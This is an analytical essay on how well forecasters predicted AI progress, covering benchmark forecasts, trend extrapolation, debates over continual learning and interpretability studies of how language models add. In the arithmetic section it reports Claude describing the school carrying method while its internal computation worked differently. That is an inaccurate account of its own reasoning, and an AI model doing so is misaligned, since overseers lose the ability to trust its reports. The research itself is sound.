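Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared what had happened over the previous 18 months with forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, AI company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

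| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
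| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

His forecasts for the two benchmarks were already higher than most of the panel's.

These forecasters underestimated how well AI would do mathematics and write programs, but they didn't predict mass unemployment (last row). Hinton's advice about radiologists had gone wrong by assuming that if AI could do a task well, it would replace the people who do it. Todd had written in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

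However, Todd's scoring is biased towards finding forecasts too low, because he graded some forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. A forecast can be marked too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be marked too high until the date arrives. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Questions about what year AI will do something have the same problem, because the ones where AI does it early are resolved first. This bias can't explain the two benchmark results, because the scores at the end of 2025 were already well above his forecasts for the end of 2026.

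### Trend lines on the same questions

In the 2022 tournament, two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than individual participants. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. FRI points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also covers all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI.

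A closer comparison comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) test of how well language models predict real events. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) extended a straight line through the models' past scores, which reached the superforecasters' level in late 2026. FRI mentions a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two. When the panel later answered nearly the same question, the median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. FRI published these results in February 2026, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses them.

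Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. If that is right, the straight line was accurate and the panel's forecast was two to seven years too late. But the panel was asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them, and FRI says its results fit a tie better than a win.

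METR, a research organisation, estimates AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of software task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

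Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. With 4.5 months, the horizon at the end of the year would be

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 5.5 hours.

Todd had forecast six hours, and in October that still looked about right. So the people who extended the recent trend did better than the panel's median. But seven months was the doubling time METR had published in 2025 for the previous six years. Much of the panel may therefore have been extending a trend too, but an older and slower one.

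Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misread what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. At low scores, he says, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds another two points expects 6% next, while someone who expects it to double again says 8%. After three more steps of the same kind, the first person is at 12% and the second at 64%. (The doubling must slow down before 100%, so the second method eventually overshoots.)

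Forecasters who expect the trend to speed up can also be too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, has AI automating AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

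### What forecasters wrote

None of these comparisons shows that the less accurate forecasters were thinking about human abilities. For that we need their reasons.

The best evidence comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results with the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts.

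| Question | Value at the time of forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
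| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue, three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The figures in brackets include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after its release, so some people probably based their forecasts on the earlier, lower scores.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen explanations and thought one likely cause was that people had remarked on how hard the test was instead of extending the trend. That looks like the difficulty assumption, since Cybench takes its tasks from contests for human professionals. But another cause was that many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

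The outcome on RE-Bench fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and people who forecast in that range tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than others did. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave hardly any reasons, so their low forecasts can't be attributed to assuming human-like mechanisms.

Extrapolating from past growth led many respondents to underestimate revenue. They expected it to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the starting figure they saw was out of date, that does not fully explain the error, because even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

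Ajeya Cotra based her 2020 forecast on the brain, yet she forecast benchmarks well a few years later, coming third out of the 421.

The 2022 tournament's teams also wrote down their reasons, and Rose Hadshar collected those that bear on the arrival of human-level AI. One team reported that some members thought AI required "a greater understanding of human mental processes", which is almost exactly the prerequisite assumption. Other forecasters who expected slow progress thought that deep learning would run into limits and that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Their view doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

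Members of one team disagreed about dates, and the team attributed this mainly to how far back they looked. Those with early dates were extending the progress of the last year or two. The others took what the team called the long view, noting that people had been making over-optimistic forecasts about AI for about 75 years. They had good grounds in forecasts like Simon's that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Most of the events in question haven't happened yet, so the two arguments can't yet be scored against each other.

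Todd's account of his worst miss is more useful, because he explains his reasoning and the outcome is known. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He missed partly because he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. People do face such a gap, and most good students never cross it. So even a forecaster who usually extended trends relied partly on a human distinction in the forecast he got most wrong.

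This evidence only weakly favours the thesis. The clearest examples are Cybench and Todd's 7%, and each has a second explanation. The panel could provide a much better test, since its members wrote 1.7 million words of reasons for their forecasts in the first three surveys alone. Researchers could sort the forecasts on each settled question by whether the writer argued from what people find hard or from a trend, and compare the errors.

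### Older predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a longer record of 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The philosopher Émile Torres appears to cite this research in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* as a reason to distrust surveys of AI experts.

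Many of the 95 dates still lay in the future in 2012, so the study measures whether the forecasters agreed with each other more than whether they were right. But if people in different decades keep saying "about 20 years", they probably base the date more on how far away feels reasonable than on any view of what intelligence requires. The comparison between machines and people would then be more a justification that forecasters add afterwards than a cause of the error.

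Expert surveys don't show such a fixed distance. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which respondents could pick any year from 2012 onwards, and the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and many researchers were probably reacting to it.

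### Which forecasts people remember

Whether forecasters seem to predict AI capabilities too late or too early depends on which forecasts are selected. Hut's hundred years for Go and the 2035 date for the Riemann hypothesis are famous because they were so late, so a list of such cases makes forecasters look too slow. In AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the most prominent public predictions, the pattern is nearly the opposite. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Four had failed, and all four predicted too much too soon, including Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only one that succeeded was a forecast of an Olympiad gold medal.

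Selection also makes trend lines look more reliable than they are. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, the AI researcher whom Marcus quotes on the Riemann proof, noted that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that computers would pass people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's review of AI in the subject, recalls that listeners took this for a joke because he had only two data points, and says the estimate now looks conservative. It was far better than the researchers' estimate of 2054. But two data points can be extrapolated to almost any date, and people tend not to retell such predictions when they fail.

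The tournament and the panel are better evidence because FRI chose the questions before the outcomes were known. But the questions aren't a random sample of things AI might do. Organisers need questions with clear answers, so they ask about benchmarks, and developers work hard to raise benchmark scores. A similar panel on household robots or driverless taxis might have produced forecasts that were too early.

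### More money and faster research

The simplest rival explanation for the late forecasts is that people underestimated how much companies would invest in AI. The tournament's participants expected far cheaper training runs than Cotra, who was roughly right about spending. Someone who expects small training runs will also expect low scores on MATH, whatever they believe about how mathematics works. The revenue forecasts also support this explanation, since even the 421 enthusiasts forecast only about half the actual figure, and revenue isn't a human ability.

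More recently, AI may have started to speed up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This could help explain why even trend lines were too slow in 2026. It is a much less likely explanation for the Olympiad result in July 2025.

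Investment and faster research explain why AI as a whole improved sooner than people expected, but not why its abilities arrived in such an unexpected order. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways, and few people in 2016 would have guessed that order. A forecaster who had known every future budget could still have got the order wrong by ranking tasks by how hard people find them. The thesis is therefore better supported as a claim about which abilities come first than about how fast AI improves overall. Most of the records concern overall speed, since nearly all of them cover abilities that arrived early.

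### When a question counts as settled

Forecasters used several definitions of an AI winning a Math Olympiad gold medal, so a person could be right about one and wrong about another in the same year. One Metaculus question required a gold-medal score on the most recent Olympiad, so that a system couldn't have seen the problems in training. In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, commenters argued about whether it was fair to train on older Olympiads, which human contestants also practise on. Other versions required a publicly available language model, or an open-source one. At one point in 2025, the expected dates for these were January and June 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). For the prize in that title, the most likely answer was 2028 or later.

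FRI announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, relying on overlapping ranges of uncertainty. For an entry by the company Cassi AI, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model and the superforecasters were equally good. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects FRI's conclusion. Its main complaint seems to be that FRI compares new models with an old round of human forecasts. Good Judgment also says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that this is a small sample, and that Metaculus's professionals had always led the machines by a wide margin. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but a new human round is a reasonable request, and FRI planned one for autumn 2026. The Metaculus argument is now out of date, because Ben Wilson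 (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie.

When AI overtakes people gradually, as on ForecastBench, changing the definition of the milestone can move its date by a year or two, which is most of the superforecasters' error there. The definition matters much less for mathematics. Even if the Navier–Stokes solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, and recognition takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the date will be about 2033, some 20 years before the researchers' forecast of 2054.

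## What this should change in AI timelines

Most forecasts of how AI would score on mathematics and programming tests were too low, but predicted dates for AI should not all move earlier by the same number of years. How far a date should move depends on how many ways a machine could gain the ability and how many abilities the predicted event requires.

### Several routes to one ability

Suppose a forecaster thinks a machine can do some task only by a human-like method, and gives researchers a 3% chance each year of making that method work. The chance that they haven't succeeded after n years is 0.97ⁿ. This falls to one half after about 23 years, which is the forecaster's median estimate.

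Suppose there are also two methods the forecaster hasn't thought of, each with a 2% chance a year. The chance that all three fail in a given year is

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.932,

and 0.932ⁿ falls to a half after about 10 years. The forecaster was right about the human-like method and still gave a date 13 years too late.

In general, if T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates when each route would first work, the ability arrives at

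T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ).

A capability arrives as soon as any route to it succeeds, so a forecast that considers only one route will be too late on average if another route has a chance of succeeding first. Bar-Hillel's forecast about machine translation went wrong in this way because he gave little thought to any route except a hand-written encyclopedia.

The drop from 23 years to 10 depends on the routes being independent. If all three depend on the same faster chips, they will tend to arrive together, and the extra two will bring the date forward by less. People who extend trends shouldn't make this correction, because a trend in test scores already includes progress by whatever method worked. For example, Levy's graph of chess ratings from 1967 to 1985 covered the years when programmers switched from selective programs to fast search, and he didn't need to know which approach would win.

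The forecaster may also have been too optimistic about the known route. If its true chance of success is 0.5% a year instead of 3%, and two other routes have a 1% chance each, the median is about 28 years, later than the original 23. Driving is probably an example, since Waymo's route and Tesla's both took much longer than developers expected.

### Goals that need many abilities

Proving a theorem is a single task. Automating all work takes a great many abilities, and the last one to arrive sets the date:

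T = max over abilities of (min over routes).

The dates in this example are invented.

| Ability | Expected route | Another route | Earliest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing any program a company needs | 2040 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job in a week | 2038 | 2041 | 2038 |
| Repairing machinery by hand | 2045 | 2050 | 2045 |

A forecaster who knows only the expected routes will predict that machines can program, do repairs and learn a job by 2045. Programming then arrives 12 years early, which shocks programmers, but the date for all three is still 2045 because repair is expected last. Even if repair arrived in 2030, the date would move only to 2038, because learning a job would then come last.

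Real forecasts are uncertain, so an early surprise usually moves the date a little. If three independent abilities each have the 10-year median from the first example, the chance that all three have arrived after n years is (1 − 0.932ⁿ)³, which reaches 50% after about 22 years. That is almost the 23 years the forecaster started with, so needing all three abilities removes nearly all the gain from extra routes. If one of the three arrived today, the median for both of the others to arrive would be about 17 years.

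But abilities aren't independent, because some make others easier to develop. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Tao, gives an example. AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, partly because a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model to practise on Amazon's checkout page. Programmers can build imitation websites for practice, but this takes a lot of work. An AI that programs well enough could build them itself, so early success at programming should help AI learn to use computers sooner. An AI that could do AI research might bring forward nearly every other ability.

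The required abilities may also be fewer than they seem. Waymo carried passengers before its cars could handle every situation, because remote staff could help. Companies can often rearrange work around what a machine lacks, so AI could transform the economy well before it can do every job. Forecasts for "most office work" and "all work" may therefore be decades apart, and an early mathematical proof by AI should change the first forecast more than the second.

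### Trends and first principles

To predict when AI will gain an ability, forecasters can extend a trend, reason from first principles about what the ability requires, or mix the two. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that trends often work better for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and first principles for tasks it can't do at all.

He gives several examples of people who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI of their time. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and assumed programmers would have to write rules for every contingency. A few years later, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the image classifiers of the time. In 2016 Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation.

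Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu took it that language models could affect about 20% of work, that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those cases, and that it would cut costs there by about 15%. The effect on the economy over ten years is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%.

Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for AI that can do things no current system can. If AI could affect 60% of work and automating 80% of that work were profitable, the same calculation would give about 7%.

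Most of these examples are weaker evidence against trend lines than Erdil suggests, because they don't extrapolate a measured quantity. Frey and Osborne made a mistake about mechanism, the kind that reasoning from first principles is supposed to prevent.

A better example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous. Assuming a starting score of 1%, linear growth would give about 11% by September, and exponential growth about 22%. GPT-6 Astra far exceeded both projections that month. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and up to 99.9% when it could also keep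 its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

To forecast abilities that AI doesn't yet have, Erdil argues that the computation and data a person's brain uses by the age of 30 must be enough for any mental task, given the right learning algorithm. Developers already have these resources for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. He assumes that evolution found it with fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, and that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. That leaves 15 to 19 factors of ten to search. He expected the developers' total to grow by three factors of ten by 2030, which gives a 16% to 20% chance that they find the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then said the real figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more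 computation.

Erdil's forecast is more careful than Moravec's, because it uses the brain only to show what would be sufficient. But the 20% comes mostly from the choice of 10⁴⁵ as the upper limit. With a limit of 10³⁵, the same method gives between 33% and 60%. The method is also open to Yudkowsky's objection that counting operations reveals little about when researchers will know how to use them. Reasoning from first principles may be the only way to forecast an ability that AI lacks entirely, but it may still be inaccurate.

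They can also mislead people about trends that already exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and gets rewards for success, than from predicting text. Progress sped up in 2026 even though developers were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which one might have expected to slow it. Patel suggests that learning so little from each attempt may help, because training then changes only what matters for success and leaves the model's other knowledge alone.

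Neither method helps much in predicting politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like up to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed, including one that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. Laws and public opinion can delay the automation of work even when the technology is ready, so forecasts of automation should be less certain than forecasts of test scores.

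### A missing core of intelligence

Some people who expect later dates think AI still lacks something that human brains have. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, makes the most detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models will never have, however much their makers improve them.

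His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brain invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brain. By contrast, he thinks language models get their abilities from enormous amounts of computation and from researchers working on one weakness after another.

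Byrnes guesses that the missing algorithm will arrive between 2030 and 2050. He expects it to need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He thinks it will become far more capable than people within about two years of first doing anything impressive. If he is right, the trend in language models' scores is almost no help in predicting when it will arrive.

One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm already, given the money at stake. Byrnes compares it with the Riemann hypothesis, which also had a large prize and which he thought might have an elegant proof that people had missed. Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude, a language model of the kind Byrnes considers a dead end, proved the hypothesis. That doesn't refute him, since an expert guided the work and the proof drew heavily on existing theory. But if he is right that language models lack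 the core he describes, the proof shows that a system without it can help solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years.

One commenter on the essay accepts that a very different kind of AI might exist but doubts that it would arrive so suddenly. Early versions would be inefficient, and developers would combine them with language models, so they would probably show up in existing trends. The commenter says the basic design of language models is also simple enough to fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took years to make them as good as they are. Chess and Go programs also took many years to get from weak human play to the top level.

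The reply is persuasive about speed. Byrnes says he won't argue in the essay about whether language models can eventually do everything people can, and he offers only one example of what they can't do. Some people can write a business plan, start a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, and he predicts that language models will never do this without human help. A single clear success would prove him wrong, but a failure would be much weaker evidence that he is right, because most people can't do it either.

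### Learning on the job

A more specific claim is that AI can't learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that to update a language model, developers have to retrain it on its old material as well as the new, while a person who can drive can learn to park without starting again. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen reports a growing sense that this is one of the largest gaps between people and AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has started a company to close it. He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

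Patel's timeline centers on when AI will be able to learn on the job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected this within "the next decade or two". AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel took this as a sign that such AI wasn't close, because a model that could learn on the job wouldn't need the practice beforehand.

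The usual reply is that a model can keep notes, or use a context window (the text it can take into account at once) long enough to hold months of experience. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that these improvements will make AI memory quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a breakthrough.

Byrnes rejects this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post with a long debate in the comments. He proposes training a language model on text with everything about linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking hard questions that the books don't answer. He strongly predicts that the model will fail.

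Byrnes bases his argument on how a language model works. For each token it produces, the model passes the whole text through a fixed number of layers. Later ideas in linear algebra depend on earlier ones, so understanding them takes many steps in order, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to do this from scratch. A student can learn about matrices one week and build on that understanding the next, but the model's weights don't change while it reads, so it has to work out what a matrix is again for every token. He thinks notes won't help, because the model has to understand the notes in the same way.

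One commenter answers that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that its first few layers can process an idea and the later layers can build on it. The commenter adds that automating AI research may not take so much new learning, since the relevant mathematics is already in the training text. Byrnes replies that good textbooks already contain clear explanations. That is true, but nobody wrote those textbooks for a language model, so his reply doesn't rule out that a model could write explanations that suit it better.

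Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Removing linear algebra from the training data would be difficult because it appears throughout science and programming. An easier version would use an unfamiliar theory that mathematicians published after the model's training ended.

There is already evidence about easier kinds of learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, and take notes. In July, three leading models did no better after 30 attempts than at the start, and all stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

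Notes started to work within about three months, as the ordinary-improvement view predicts. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* also found that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings has been doubling roughly every three months. Neither result refutes Byrnes, because a player of Earthborne Rangers needs to learn good tactics but hardly any new concepts. But both results make it risky to forecast a late date just because models can't learn on the job today.

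### Few examples and the physical world

Patel accepts an estimate that language models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. He thinks this matters most for work that nobody can repeat thousands of times in a simulator, such as winning an election. If he is right, AI should remain much weaker at such work than at programming, even as its test scores rise. The counterargument is that a model is trained once and then used in billions of conversations, so the speed that matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a single conversation.

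On that measure, one forecast that was reasonable in March had failed by September. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. When Astra could keep its hidden reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles.

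The games are small, though, and the same move always has the same effect. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score isn't proof of general intelligence. Astra kept track of objects and rules in a compact notation of its own, which shows that it can build a model of a simple invented world, but not that it could predict how a wet rope or a pile of laundry will behave.

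Byrnes notes that a person who has never used a particular remote-controlled robot can get much better at it within hours, without a research project. If a general-purpose AI could do the same with a robot it hadn't trained on, it would be hard to argue that it lacked a usable model of the physical world. If AI still needs a large new dataset for each robot, forecasts of when it will be able to do manual work should stay late, regardless of its progress in mathematics.

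### Mixing the methods

Forecasters who aren't sure whether something is missing can put a probability on it. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that language models can automate most office work with only ordinary improvements. If they can, the trend suggests an 80% chance that it happens by 2032. If they can't, and it takes a new kind of learning, the chance by 2032 is only 15%. The overall chance is

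0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 54%.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how much each piece of evidence should matter. If a language model passed Byrnes's linear algebra test, the forecaster might raise the 60% to 85%, and the overall chance would rise to about 70%. Another proof of a famous conjecture might hardly change the overall chance, because both views are now compatible with one. Averaging a trend-based date with a later one, as Todd often did, doesn't show which results to watch.

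Patel had put a human-like learner a decade or two away. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he expected superintelligence, a stronger capability, by 2030. Many people had revised their dates after METR reported that AI research was accelerating. Such a report is a good reason to expect faster progress with the current approach, but a weaker reason to think that this approach will produce every ability on the list.

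## What a correct answer shows about underlying ability

Forecasters who rely on test results have to decide how much they can infer about a model's other abilities from a good score. This is fairly easy with people, because we know roughly how they arrive at answers. We mostly don't know how language models do, but researchers have worked out part of how they perform one simple task, adding two numbers.

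### 36 plus 59

A child adding 36 and 59 by the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Researchers traced which features (patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable) led to the answer, and found two pathways working in parallel.

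One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

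When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned how to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. If a child described carrying the 1, a teacher could reasonably take that as evidence of how the child did the sum.

Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. But the researchers tested the last-digit pathway by interfering with it. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when Claude fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 (the year before the journal's first volume) plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. So the feature affects the answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum.

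### Rules of thumb or an algorithm

Other researchers have given conflicting descriptions of how openly available models do addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for 21 + 17, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a small set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

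Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron made numbers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 would fit all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

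*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models do use an algorithm. They represent a number by its size and also by its position on several circles, which work like clock dials. On a dial with ten positions, each is 36° from the next, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. A network can combine two angles using the identity

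cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

On a dial with a hundred positions, the sum of 36 and 59 is at 342°, the position for 95. The positions are 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° shifts the answer by almost three. On the ten-position dial, the same error still leaves the angle closest to 5. A model that uses both dials gets a rough size from one and a reliable last digit from the other, much as Claude does. The paper suggests that models use dials because adding sizes directly would be less accurate, just as people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule.

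Both papers study GPT-J. One reports that it has no robust algorithm, and the other reports that it has a sophisticated one. Both may be right, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is roughly what a researcher would find by looking at one point on a dial. Part of the disagreement is over how tidy a procedure must be to count as an algorithm.

Where a model's method stops working matters more for predicting its behaviour. The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, while a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is useless for 20-digit numbers. A test drawn only from the about 500,000 additions with an answer of 1,000 or less wouldn't distinguish the two methods, however many questions it had.

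### Explaining a concept without applying it

Claude's account of how it did arithmetic described a correct way to add, but not the method Claude had used. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that explain a concept correctly can also apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, and the researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Models may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. If so, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept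 wrong. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined.

| Task | Average failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
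| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper gives 55% for the first task because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said the word didn't rhyme.

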